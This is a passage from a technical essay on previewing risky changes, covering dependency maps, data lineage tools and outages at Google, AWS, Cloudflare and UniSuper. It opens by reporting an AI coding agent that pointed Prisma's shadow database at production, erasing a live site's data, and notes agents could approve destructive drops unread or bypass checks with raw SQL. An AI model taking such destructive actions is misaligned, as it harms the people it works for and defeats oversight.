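The preview itself erased the database. Prisma works out the schema that a folder of past migrations produces by running them all in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent had supplied the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied it without a confirmation prompt and began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because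 the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, and the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

The same command had already destroyed at least one other production database. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) asked the hosting company Railway for help after the command wiped a production database on 22 May. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) describes the same accident happening to another Railway customer. By April 2026, the current version of Prisma no longer had the option that supplies the shadow address, as the code change *fix(schema-engine): remove reference to removed --shadow-database-url flag from error message* (happinessee, 2026) shows, so the May and July accidents presumably involved older versions.

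### What Prisma changed

In 2025, Prisma had already added a check that detects popular AI agents and requires explicit confirmation before they can run `migrate reset`, which wipes a database (Burk, 2025, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*). As Burk describes it, the check wouldn't have stopped the Supabase accident, because that agent ran a different command.

Prisma 8, which followed the July accident, makes larger changes, though Prisma was already developing it when the accident happened. It has no reset command or shadow database, and it computes a migration by comparing two stored versions of the schema without connecting to any database. That removes the cause of the Supabase accident. Each database also stores a marker with its schema version, and a migration won't run unless the marker matches the version the migration starts from.

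Madden writes that this check stops a migration aimed at the wrong database, but it would do so only if the two databases were at different versions. If a company's test and production databases have the same schema, the marker matches in both, and the check can pass even when the address is wrong.

Prisma 8 also keeps a way to accept data loss. When `db update` would destroy data and no one can answer a prompt, the command stops and lists the destructive operations. An agent can then accept them with `-y`, which covers only the operations in the current plan. This is much safer than a flag that accepts any loss, but an agent that doesn't read the list could still approve 87 drops. Any agent with the database password can also bypass Prisma and send its own SQL.

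Prisma plans a service for its hosted databases that would test each migration on a duplicate of production. Madden writes that engineers will know "with certainty" whether the migration is safe to deploy. The test would catch a slow rewrite like Honeycomb's if the duplicate is full-sized, but it would probably miss a lock queue like Handshake's.

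## What service dependency maps leave out

A duplicate of a production database doesn't include the programs that use it. To find those programs, many companies keep a service dependency map, a dependency graph in which each arrow runs from a service to one it calls. A large website may consist of thousands of microservices, small programs that call one another over the network.

### Three ways to build a map

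Tracing follows individual requests. The first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, and each service that later works on it records an entry called a span. The span contains the identifier, the service's name and a reference to the parent span that caused it. In *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, Krasnovsky (2025) turned these records into a map by drawing an arrow from the service in each parent span to the service in its child span and removing duplicate arrows.

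Tracing covers only services whose code or libraries record spans. A map built from network flows also covers the rest, because it relies on connections between machines. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, Trivedi and Pranava (2026) attached a monitoring program to the Linux kernel and found 32 dependencies among 20 services in three minutes. They had written the test system and sent steady traffic to every service, so they make no claim about rarely used paths. On a separate server near full load, the monitoring raised the median response time from 112 to 542 milliseconds. Trivedi and Pranava therefore recommend running it at quiet times, when some paths may not be in use.

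Network address translation (NAT) makes flows harder to interpret. It rewrites the addresses on packets as they cross from one network to another, so an observer may see a gateway's address instead of the service behind it. Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, ran four tools on a demonstration shop and measured recall, the share of the real arrows that each tool found:

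| Tool | No NAT | NAT on the servers | NAT outside the servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caretta | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepFlow | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coroot | 81% | 75% | 19% |
| Ripple | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ripple, the researchers' own tool, adds an identifier to a packet so that the receiving machine can recognise the sender. With NAT outside the servers, only 46% of the arrows Coroot reported were real. In another test application, no tool found more than 79% of the arrows even without NAT, because some services exchanged no traffic during the test.

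Other tools read program code and deployment files without running anything, so they can find calls that haven't happened yet. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 17 small and medium-sized Java applications. The best tool had an F1 score of 0.86, and a combination of four reached 0.91. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported items that are real) and recall (the share of real items that are reported). Connections between services are harder to detect than the services themselves because programs can communicate in many ways.

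A program may also wait until a request arrives to choose which service to call. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) constructs an example in which a gateway picks a service by request type, and nobody has registered that dependency. An AI agent investigating a failure finds the missing dependency in the traces.

Once the map exists, a reader finds what a change could reach by following the arrows backwards. Take this small shop:

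```
website → checkout → payment → card-vault
           refunds → payment
```

A change to `card-vault` could affect `payment`, then `checkout` and `refunds`, and finally `website`.

### Direction, timing and tolerance

A change to a service can harm the services it calls as well as its callers, but following the arrows backwards finds only the callers. Suppose an engineer changes `checkout` so that it retries every failed call five times. If `payment` starts to fail, it may receive up to six times its usual traffic from `checkout` and take longer to recover. A backwards search from `checkout` returns only its caller, `website`. Searching in both directions would find `payment`, but in a densely connected system it would also return nearly everything else.

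The arrows in a dependency map also don't show when a broken dependency will cause a failure. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (2022) distinguishes services that another service needs at runtime from those it needs only during deployment. If an engineer breaks a deployment dependency, the dependent service keeps working until its next deployment, which may be months later.

Callers also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A shop can do without product recommendations for an hour, but not without payments. *AID* (2021), which uses examples from Huawei's cloud, criticises existing tools for treating dependency as yes-or-no. Some later work still does this, such as *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025), which treats all calls as equally critical.

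Krasnovsky tested how well a map of this kind predicts failures. The experiment used the map of a demonstration shop to estimate how many requests would succeed with some services down, then switched off randomly chosen services to check:

| Services switched off | Predicted success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% | 68% |
| 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 90% | 5% | 17% |

The map predicted the general decline fairly well but underestimated it when only one or two services were down, which is probably the case engineers face most often.

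In the same shop, `checkout` sends messages to an accounting service through Kafka, a message queue. Treating those arrows as essential instead of ignoring them changed the predictions by at most about 0.001 percentage points. But the experiment counted only the immediate response to the customer, who can still place an order when accounting is down. If the queue discards old messages before accounting comes back, the missing sales may go unnoticed until someone closes the month's books.

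### Rarely used paths

Krasnovsky's shop recorded a trace for every request, yet the number of arrows on its dependency map still varied between 22 and 30 from run to run. Large companies usually keep only a sample of their traces. According to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), a common method is to choose a fixed share of requests at random, such as 5%, before their outcome is known. *Gleaner* (2026) notes that this method is very likely to discard rare patterns.

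Suppose a company traces 1% of its requests, and customers use a certain path 20 times in a month. The chance that at least one of those uses appears on the month's map is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

If a path is used 20 times a month and 1% of requests are sampled, a map built from one month of records has about an 18% chance of including it. Sampling 5% of requests would raise that chance to 64%. At 1% sampling, a 95% chance would require about 300 uses, or 15 months of records, and a map covering 15 months would also include many calls that no longer happen. At 1% sampling, a monthly job that sends a single request has a 1% chance of appearing in any given month.

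A service with no arrows leading to it may still be in use, so an engineer or agent may be wrong to delete it. Some companies wait until each request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace, so they can retain the unusual ones. Another option is to count every call between each pair of services and store full traces for only a few. Neither method reveals a path that nobody has used since the records began.

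### Calls during failover

Many systems have calls that matter only when something else has failed. On 20 October 2026, a building that hosts one zone of a Google Cloud region in the UK lost power, and work moved to the region's two other zones. BigQuery had severe delays for about five hours. Google Cloud (2026) attributes most of the delays to an essential job that relied on autoscaling and couldn't add capacity during the failover. A map from an ordinary week could have included that dependency without showing that it was a risk. Google has since removed the dependency.

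Engineers can discover such calls by switching off a zone and tracing what happens. The test has to be realistic, because switching off an empty zone at night doesn't produce the same calls or load as a real outage.

### Messages that lose their trace

Queues leave gaps in the map even in systems with good tracing. Suppose `checkout` puts an order in a queue and a worker in another service picks it up later. If the message contains the order but not the trace identifier, the worker starts a new trace, and the map has no arrow from `checkout` to the worker. Ordinary tests don't catch this because the order still goes through.

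In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for breaks of this kind in the systems behind a large short-video platform and found at least one in 673 of 1,133 services. Their repair system, which uses AI coding agents, reduced the share of calls with a break that needed fixing from 20.1% to 8.6% in 112 days. In one part of the platform, the first round of repairs covered 586 services with new breaks and the second covered 637, partly because the repaired traces revealed deeper calls.

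Some traces correctly start without a parent. In a sample of 1,088 calls without a parent, 53% came from periodic jobs and other work that didn't belong to a user's request, and only 16% had lost their connection to one. A tool that joined every parentless trace to the nearest request would therefore add many false dependencies to the map.

As Landau and colleagues explain, a map of network flows would show the sender connected to the queue and the queue connected to the receiver. It wouldn't show which senders' messages go to which receivers. If 30 services send messages through one queue and 30 receive them, there are 900 possible links between senders and receivers, of which perhaps 40 are real.

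### Shared resources and recovery tools

Two services can fail together without calling each other if both rely on the same building, disk or piece of text. The label in Reddit's cluster was a shared piece of text. In April 2023, a fire forced the shutdown of one of three buildings in Google's europe-west9 region. Many services there stored data in Spanner, a database that keeps several copies of its data and needs a majority of them to work. According to Google Cloud (2023), the copies were not correctly distributed across the buildings, so losing one building took down the systems that customers use to create and change resources.

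A service map would have shown many arrows leading to Spanner but not which building held each copy. Google had a similar problem in the power loss of October 2026, when Apigee X, a product that manages access to other companies' programs, had two of its three copies in the failed zone and returned errors for more than seven hours. In both cases, a simple query for each copy's location would have revealed the danger in advance.

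Recovery tools are also easy to leave out, since engineers may need them only when the rest of the system is broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that during the October 2025 outage, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery. The customer support website moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account system that failed to respond, but the account system responded with invalid data. A map could have correctly shown that the site depended on the account system without showing which kinds of failure the site could tolerate.

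### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

The June 2025 outage, the earlier example of a dormant effect, shows what even a complete map would leave out. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full. The outage began in Service Control, which checks policies and quotas for requests to Google's APIs. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from that region's database tables. Google copies changes in those tables to every region.

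On 29 May, Google added code for a new quota check and released it region by region. The code would crash if it read a blank field, but no existing policy triggered the crash, so the release appeared to go well everywhere. Google hadn't put the code behind a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually. According to the report, a flag would have exposed the fault in testing.

A complete dependency map would have looked the same before and after this release, because Service Control still read the same tables. It would have shown that many Google services depend on Service Control, but it would have shown the same for a harmless release.

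At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the tables. The map would have listed Service Control as a reader of those tables, but not shown that the fields were blank or that the code couldn't handle them. Running the new code on the new policy in a test region would have revealed the crash, much as loading the oversized file would have at Cloudflare.

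Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. A complete map would have been most useful here, because it would have shown that one edit reaches every region, so releasing code gradually offers little protection if the data that triggers it spreads all at once. But a map built from request traces would probably omit these connections, because the copying happens outside any customer's request. Even if the map included them, a reader would still have to know that the copying takes seconds rather than days. Google said after the outage that it would spread such data gradually, with time for checks.

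Service Control then crashed repeatedly in region after region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere with an emergency switch Google had included in the release. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the database at about the same time and overloaded it. Recovery in one of them, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

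According to the report, the cause was a lack of randomized exponential backoff, the same kind of growing, random pauses that help a migration get its lock. For example, if 6,000 copies restarted in the same second, the database would get 6,000 requests in that second, but only 10 a second if the restarts were spread evenly over ten minutes. The map would have included the arrow from Service Control to the database, but most readers would take it to mean that a database failure could stop Service Control. On 12 June, Service Control's restarts harmed the database instead, and the harm depended on how many copies restarted together.

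Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no alert. Ventrata began investigating 42 minutes after the bad policy arrived and identified Google as the cause 18 minutes later. A complete map would have shown long before the outage that the status page depended on Google Cloud, even if nobody had predicted a blank field.

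### A timing fault at AWS

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with two automated processes that acted in an unlucky order. They managed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three programs called Enactors independently copy the latest list into DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. An Enactor checks that its list is newer than the current one, but only once, before it starts. AWS describes the following sequence:

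1. One Enactor checked its list and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newest list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old lists and deleted the one now in use, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

A service map would show the Planner, the Enactors and the DNS service, with the same arrows on the day of the outage as on any other day. It cannot show which program finishes first. To find such a timing fault in advance, engineers can build a model of the automation and have a program try many possible orders of events.

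A map would also have misled a reader about how long the effects would last. AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new servers normally. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical machines had lost many of the leases it needed to put new servers on them. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, joined the queue again and added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this. Service didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after DynamoDB did. Servers already running stayed healthy throughout.

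One part of the outage involved a dependency that was simply missing from the map. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't run queries with one type of login in any region, because Redshift was calling a login service in the failed region. A map that labelled each call with its region would have shown this dependency.

### Network models that compute untested paths

Engineers can map one type of dependency, network reachability, without waiting for traffic to reveal it. Routers and firewalls forward packets according to rules in their configuration, and a program can apply those rules itself. Batfish, an open-source tool that does this, computes which parts of a network can reach each other, including by routes that no packet has ever taken. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) lists what-if analysis among Batfish's strengths.

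Suppose a payroll program normally reaches its database through router A and would switch to router B if A failed. An engineer cleaning up B's firewall rules removes the one that allows payroll traffic. No traffic uses B, so a map built from traces or network flows doesn't change, and payroll works until A fails a year later. If the engineer removes A from a network model and computes the routes under the old and new rules, the results show immediately that payroll would lose access to its database.

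This example is the best evidence that previews can reveal delayed effects. The damage is a year away and depends on a rare failure, but the rules that would cause it are already written down, and the tool can apply them today.

Auge and colleagues combined models of this kind with five AI agents that read a description of a proposed change, plan tests and run them on a digital copy of the network. In trials on invented changes and past incidents at a large internet provider, the system detected all the errors in 6 to 7 minutes. The agents used the outdated GPT-4o, so the network model probably accounts for much of this success. A person still has to approve each change.

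Batfish models routes and access rules but not the amount of traffic. In the power loss of October 2026, work could reach Google's two surviving zones, but it was more than they could handle. Network simulators can estimate such overloads if given the expected traffic. Emulators run the router makers' own software and can catch quirks that Batfish misses, but they need much more computing power.

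Engineers can't easily build an equally reliable model for services. Routers follow a limited set of documented rules, whereas a service can run any code its programmers wrote. To predict the Google outage, a model of Service Control would have had to include what its new code did with a blank field.

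## What lineage queries reveal about data changes

Data pipelines are easier to model than services, because much of their logic is in SQL, which a program can analyse without running it. A pipeline is a chain of jobs that copy, filter and combine tables until the results reach a report or another program. Lineage is a record of where each piece of data came from and which jobs it passed through. Before altering a column, an engineer can query this record to find the tables and reports that would receive the altered values.

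*LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) distinguishes table-level lineage, which links whole tables, from column-level lineage, which links each output column to the input columns it relies on. Column-level lineage gives much shorter lists of what a change could affect. For example, an orders table might feed 60 reports, only five of which use its discount column.

### Parsing SQL and recording runs

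One way to collect lineage is to parse the SQL. In dbt, a widely used tool for building tables in a data warehouse, each table or view is a "model", usually a file with one `SELECT` statement. This model, `daily_revenue`, adds up a shop's paid orders by day:

```sql
SELECT order_date, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM {{ ref('stg_orders') }}
WHERE status = 'paid'
GROUP BY order_date
```

The `ref` expression inserts the name of another model's table and adds an arrow from `stg_orders` to `daily_revenue` in dbt's dependency graph. By parsing the rest of the query, dbt can also work out that `revenue` comes from `amount`. It can do this without running the model, so the lineage can include a job that won't run until next month.

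The other way is to have jobs report what they read and write. OpenLineage is an open standard for such reports. When a run starts or finishes, the software running it sends an event that lists the job, its inputs and its outputs. An event can also include column-level detail. For `revenue`, the main part would look like this:

```
orders.amount  ->  DIRECT,   AGGREGATION
orders.status  ->  INDIRECT, FILTER
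```

OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* distinguishes direct inputs, which supply a value, from indirect inputs, which affect the result without supplying it. According to dbt Labs' *Column-level lineage*, dbt's version covers only the `SELECT` part of a query, not joins or filters, so it can miss indirect inputs. For example, suppose a query calculates daily revenue from rows whose status is "paid". If an engineer renames that status to "settled", daily revenue drops to zero, but dbt's column-level lineage has no arrow from `status` to `revenue`.

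Reports from running jobs, like maps of running services, leave out rare events. If a company adopts OpenLineage on 10 March, a monthly job doesn't appear in the graph until it runs on 1 April, and that may be the run that fails.

These reports can also add false arrows to the lineage graph. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain in *Toward More Precise Lineage* that OpenLineage's basic rule is that every input of a job feeds every output. A job that copies table A to C and B to D therefore gets four arrows, two of them false. If a job copied 20 tables separately, the graph would have 400 arrows, and only 20 would be real. Column-level detail can correct this, but many jobs don't supply it.

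Obuchowski and colleagues proposed a format for recording exactly which of a job's inputs feed which outputs. It can also describe data that one job passes to another in memory, which the older format can't. The OpenLineage 1.53.0 documentation includes part of this format in the *Lineage Dataset Facet*. Existing software can keep sending the old kind of event, and the developers expect the transition to take years.

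### Finding everything downstream of one column

In dbt, a plus sign after a model's name selects the model and everything downstream of it:

```
dbt ls --select "stg_orders+"
```

The command doesn't connect to the database or run any queries, according to dbt Labs' *About dbt ls (list) command*, which makes it a safe one to give an agent. But it works on whole models. For columns, version 2 of dbt can write the lineage to a local file and display it:

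```
dbt compile --generate-info-schema --static-analysis strict
dbt show --info column_lineage
```

Running these locally matters for a preview, because dbt's online catalog updates its lineage only after a run in production or staging.

Marquez, a server that stores OpenLineage events, can return the graph for a single column. A query for everything downstream of `amount` would look like this:

```
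GET /api/v1/column-lineage
    ?nodeId=datasetField:shop:orders:amount
    &depth=20
    &withDownstream=true
```

The last setting, `withDownstream`, is easy to miss. It is false by default in the code that Marquez published when it introduced the query, so a query that omits it returns where the column came from but not where it goes. An agent that left it out could conclude that nothing uses the column.

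Permissions can also shorten the list. Google Cloud offers a lineage search that follows arrows across projects, but only projects the caller has permission to see. An agent with access only to the sales project might not find the finance job that reads the sales tables.

### Adding the job schedules

Lineage is better than the other previews for predicting delayed effects because it identifies the jobs that will act later, many of which run at fixed times. The queries above don't return those times, so an engineer has to get them from the scheduler, the program that starts the jobs. The engineer can then work out the date of each follow-on effect.

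For example, at 03:00 on 3 March an engineer alters `orders.amount` so that new orders no longer include tax. A lineage query finds two jobs that read the column directly:

| Job | Schedule (UTC) | First run after the change | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly sales report | Daily at 02:00 | 4 March, 02:00 | 23 hours |
| Monthly finance job | The 1st of each month at 03:00 | 1 April, 03:00 | 29 days |

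The nightly report ran an hour before the change, so everybody sees normal figures on 3 March. On 1 April, the finance job adds up March's orders, mixing about two days with tax and 29 days without it, and neither job returns an error.

If a job reads another job's output, the engineer has to work out when each job is affected, in order. A job's first affected run is the first one that starts after an affected input is ready. Suppose the sales report instead reads a summary table that another job rebuilds every night at 02:30. The summary changes at 02:30 on 4 March, half an hour after that night's report, so the report doesn't change until 02:00 on 5 March. The delay is now 47 hours, although both jobs run every day.

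The dates also show how long the engineer needs to be able to undo the change. If the company keeps database backups for 14 days, the last backup from before the change expires around 17 March, two weeks before the finance job runs. The engineer could keep a copy of the old values until April, or run the finance job early on test data.

This method gives the date of the first wrong result, but people may not notice it until later. It can't give a date for a job that somebody starts by hand or one that waits for an event, such as a customer's refund.

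### SQLMesh's plan

SQLMesh is a tool for building tables from SQL models, like dbt, with a preview similar to `terraform plan`. It compares the project's files with a target environment, such as production, and lists the models that differ, the models downstream of them and the periods of data it has to recompute. If an engineer adds a filter to `daily_revenue` to exclude test orders, the plan might include this:

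```
Directly Modified: shop.daily_revenue (Breaking)
└── Indirectly Modified Children:
    └── shop.monthly_finance (Indirect Breaking)

Models needing backfill:
├── shop.daily_revenue:   2026-01-01 - 2026-03-02
└── shop.monthly_finance: 2026-01-01 - 2026-02-28
```

"Backfill" means computing the model's data for those dates. SQLMesh's *Plans* describes three kinds of change:

- *Breaking.* SQLMesh recomputes the model and everything downstream of it.
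- *Non-breaking.* It recomputes only the model itself.
- *Forward-only.* It keeps the existing table and applies the new logic to later data, unless the engineer gives an earlier start date.

SQLMesh decides whether a change is breaking by parsing the old and new SQL into trees and listing the edits that turn one into the other. According to Tobiko Data, which developed SQLMesh, it classed only the addition of output columns as non-breaking, except when the addition involved a function that can change the number of rows. Swapping two conditions joined by `AND` counted as breaking, although it doesn't affect the result. Such false alarms waste computing time, but that is better than leaving a downstream table out of date.

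A new column can still cause trouble outside the project, for example in a program that reads an exported file by column position. Inside the project, the risk is `SELECT *`, which picks up every column. Tobiko Data wrote that this wasn't a problem because SQLMesh replaces the star with the actual column names, but SQLMesh's documentation calls the check "best-effort" and recommends listing columns explicitly.

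SQLMesh can also expose a delayed failure earlier. An engineer can first apply the plan to a development environment, where SQLMesh runs the affected models. If the new filter breaks the finance model, the failure can appear there on 3 March, with February's data, instead of in production on 1 April.

But this depends on the dates the engineer chooses. With `--start '1 day ago'`, SQLMesh skips a monthly model because one day doesn't contain a complete month. The output is easy to mistake for success:

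```
SKIP: No model batches to execute
```

Adding `--min-intervals 1` makes SQLMesh compute at least one full month.

Returning to an earlier version is quick while its table still exists, but a clean-up process eventually deletes unused tables. An engineer who learns of a mistake from a monthly report may find the old table already deleted. Forward-only changes are harder to reverse even before any clean-up, because the old and new versions share one table.

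### Comparing the data itself

Once both versions of a table exist, an engineer can compare their contents. This query counts the days on which revenue differs or appears in only one version:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM prod.daily_revenue AS p
FULL JOIN dev.daily_revenue AS d USING (order_date)
WHERE p.revenue IS DISTINCT FROM d.revenue;
```

If the filter should remove a few test orders but the query finds a difference on every day of the year, something is probably wrong. The comparison covers only cases in the data, so a mistake in handling leap days won't show up in a test on last month's orders.

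Simpler comparisons use only row counts and column totals, which can miss real errors. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) put faults into data pipelines to test AI agents and found that a check of this kind missed 11 of 64 faults.

### How much lineage the tools find

Kwok and colleagues also measured the accuracy of SQLGlot, the parsing library that SQLMesh uses. In their November 2026 study, they altered one source column at a time in 13 data projects, reran the SQL and noted which output columns changed. SQLGlot detected 904 of the 958 cases (94%) in which an output took its value from the altered column, with no false positives. It detected none of the 225 cases in which the altered column affected a total only through a join or a grouping, which lowered its detection rate to 76% across both kinds.

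Real warehouses may be harder than these test cases. Kwok and colleagues generated ten of the 13 projects from an existing set of test databases, and more than 90% of the 958 cases involved simple queries.

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues worked through an example in which the owner of an online shop wants to edit a column called `page`. One view keeps only the rows that two other queries have in common, so editing `page` can remove a whole row and affect every column of the view. An older tool, SQLLineage, listed four columns that the view didn't have, then missed four real ones in the next view because of a `SELECT *`. GPT-4o found the columns that copy `page`, but not those it affects indirectly. The researchers' own tool, LineageX, handled all of this correctly, but they only demonstrated it and didn't report an overall accuracy rate.

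Parsing gets harder when a pipeline mixes languages. For *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025), Yin, Chen and colleagues collected 50 scripts in use at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#, and experts traced 1,700 output columns by hand. The researchers then asked language models to do the same and scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving 0 if it didn't list exactly the right source columns. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.42 with instructions alone, 0.67 with one example, and 0.77 when the example included an expert's reasoning.

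GPT-4.1's average score of 0.77 means that it found the right source columns at least 77% of the time, averaged across scripts, because wrong columns scored nothing. The study dates from August 2025 and its models are well behind those of late 2026, so a repeat would probably give better results. An engineer would still want to check a model's answer against a parser's for SQL code.

### Uses that leave no arrow

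All these measurements concern code that somebody gave to the tool, but a company's data also goes to places that no tool tracks. For example, someone in finance may download a table every quarter and paste it into a spreadsheet. The lineage then ends at the download, if it includes the download at all.

dbt lets a team declare outside uses by hand as "exposures", such as the weekly dashboard in dbt Labs' *Node selector methods*, but somebody has to write and update the entries. Paradime, which sells software for working with dbt, extends column lineage into dashboards and other tools that a customer has connected to it. For the rest, an engineer can search the database's query log, if it goes back far enough, to see who has read the table and then ask them why.

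Notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, are also hard to trace because people run the pieces of code in any order and overwrite variables as they go. The saved file therefore may not show how a result came about. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes tools that record what ran.

Machine-learning models can retain the effects of old data for months. Suppose the shop trained a fraud detector in January, when `amount` included tax. From 3 March, the detector receives a smaller `amount` for each new order than it did for similar orders in training, so it may miss more fraud without returning an error. If the engineer had deleted old orders instead, the detector wouldn't change until the next training run. Zhang and colleagues mention Vamsa, a tool that finds which columns a Python script used for training. It could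 supply the missing arrow.

A dbt model can generate some of its SQL from the values in a column when the job runs, for instance to create one output column for each payment method. dbt Labs calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because dbt has to query the database before it can determine what SQL to parse. If a shop starts to accept gift cards, the next run adds a column, and a report with a fixed list of columns leaves gift-card sales out of its total. dbt can't trace columns through models written in Python, and typing a table name directly into the SQL instead of using `ref` can break the lineage.

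### Changes of meaning

The tax change doesn't alter the column's name or type. A lineage query still returns the right jobs, but the engineer may see no reason to run one. If the edit is in the website's checkout code, SQLMesh's plan shows no differences, because none of the SQL has changed.

Kwok and colleagues give an example in which the SQL does change. A shifted date makes a currency table supply the previous day's exchange rates. The rates pass through two more tables to a dashboard, which shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error and no failed test. A viewer could easily take the 2.4% gap for normal variation. Computing the same day's revenue with the old and new SQL would rule out that explanation, because both would use the same orders.

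### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

In the Cloudflare outage, a correct change to database permissions led to an oversized file that crashed the company's traffic software. Prince gives enough detail to check each step against the lineage tools.

The database, ClickHouse, spreads its data across many machines. Users query tables in a database called `default`, which fetch their rows from underlying tables in another database, `r0`. The job that built the file listed "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots, with this query:

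```sql
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
ORDER BY name;
```

`system.columns` is a built-in table that lists the columns a user is allowed to see. The duplicate entries came from `r0`, whose columns became visible when the permissions changed.

The change reached the ClickHouse machines gradually, so at first each run produced a good or a bad file depending on which machine handled the query. Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They stopped the job and sent out an older file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. An older version of the traffic software showed customers no errors, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so rules that blocked bots also blocked many real people.

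Lineage tools could have recorded some of the links in this chain:

| Link | Could a lineage tool have recorded it? |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions → contents of `system.columns` | No, because dbt and OpenLineage link data and jobs, not permissions |
| `system.columns` → feature file | Yes, if the job reported its input and output through OpenLineage |
| Feature file → traffic software | Only if somebody declared it or the software reported what it read |

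The first arrow, where the engineers made their change, was missing. A SQL parser would have found that the query reads `system.columns`, but not that the result depends on who runs it. It probably wouldn't have linked the query to `http_requests_features` either, because that name appears only as text in a filter, much like the label in Reddit's cluster.

Even with a complete graph, an engineer might have judged the change safe, because listing each of the usual 60 or so features twice would have produced a file of about 120, well under the limit of 200. Prince says only that the number of rows "more than" doubled.

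The engineers could probably have found the job by searching the database's query log for reads of `system.columns`, since the job ran every five minutes. They could then have run its query on one machine with the new permissions and one without, and compared the row counts. The gradual rollout provided both kinds of machine, but the job sent out its files without this comparison. Cloudflare has since said it will check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, which would stop an oversized file even if nobody had traced its source.

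## Effects that wait for a date or a threshold, as in the UniSuper deletion

In the lineage example, an engineer could work out the date of each wrong report from the job schedules. At UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, Google's cloud ran some of the fund's systems for about a year and then deleted them. The deletion date came from a setting that nobody had filled in.

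### A one-year term that nobody chose

UniSuper was moving roughly 1,900 virtual machines from two data centres in Melbourne to Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs such machines in a "private cloud" for a single customer. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google operators used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds in early 2023 and left one parameter blank. The system filled in a default, which Google describes as "then unknown", of a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. Google says that the operators followed its control procedures, so those procedures evidently didn't catch the blank parameter.

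After the term ended, the system deleted UniSuper's private cloud without warning. Google warns customers before carrying out deletions they request, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one. A warning triggered by the deletion itself would have reached UniSuper.

Engineers from both companies worked around the clock for days to rebuild the systems. According to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), members could log in again from midday on 9 May 2024, and the last services returned on 15 May. Pension payments and investments continued throughout the outage. An audit later confirmed that the cloud provider was at fault, and UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that no member data was lost.

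### Checking the backups and the dates

According to Google, the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds and did not affect the fund's backups in Google Cloud Storage, which were in the same region. Google says that those backups and third-party backup software were both instrumental in the recovery. This contradicts a common version of the story, in which UniSuper lost everything it kept with Google and recovered only because it had backups elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024, republished in 2026) gives that version.

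The joint statement that UniSuper (2024) published on 8 May described a deletion across "two geographies" and credited backups held with another provider, without mentioning the ones at Google. Google later clarified that the deletion affected two zones of a single region, and UniSuper added a note to its statement linking to the clarification. Using two zones could protect the fund from a fire or power cut in one of them, but both belonged to the same private cloud, so they had the same end date.

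The dates don't fit together perfectly. The Pragmatic Engineer has the outage starting on 29 April, but UniSuper's first notice is from 2 May. UniSuper also says it restored everything within 14 days, which points to a start around 1 May. (The fund had at first planned to show members their balances as of 29 April, which may be where the earlier date comes from.)

A one-year term that ended around 1 May 2024 would have begun around 1 May 2023, which is a little late for "early 2023". iTnews' *UniSuper 60 percent complete in cloud shift* reports that the fund began moving its systems in March. If the private cloud was set up then, its term would have ended more than a month before the outage. Google may have set up this private cloud later, or the system may have deleted it some weeks after the term ended. Google's account doesn't give the term's exact start or end date.

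### What a preview would have shown on the day of provisioning

Google doesn't say whether its internal tool had a preview. If it had one, the result would have depended on the type:

- A dry run that checks only permissions would have passed.
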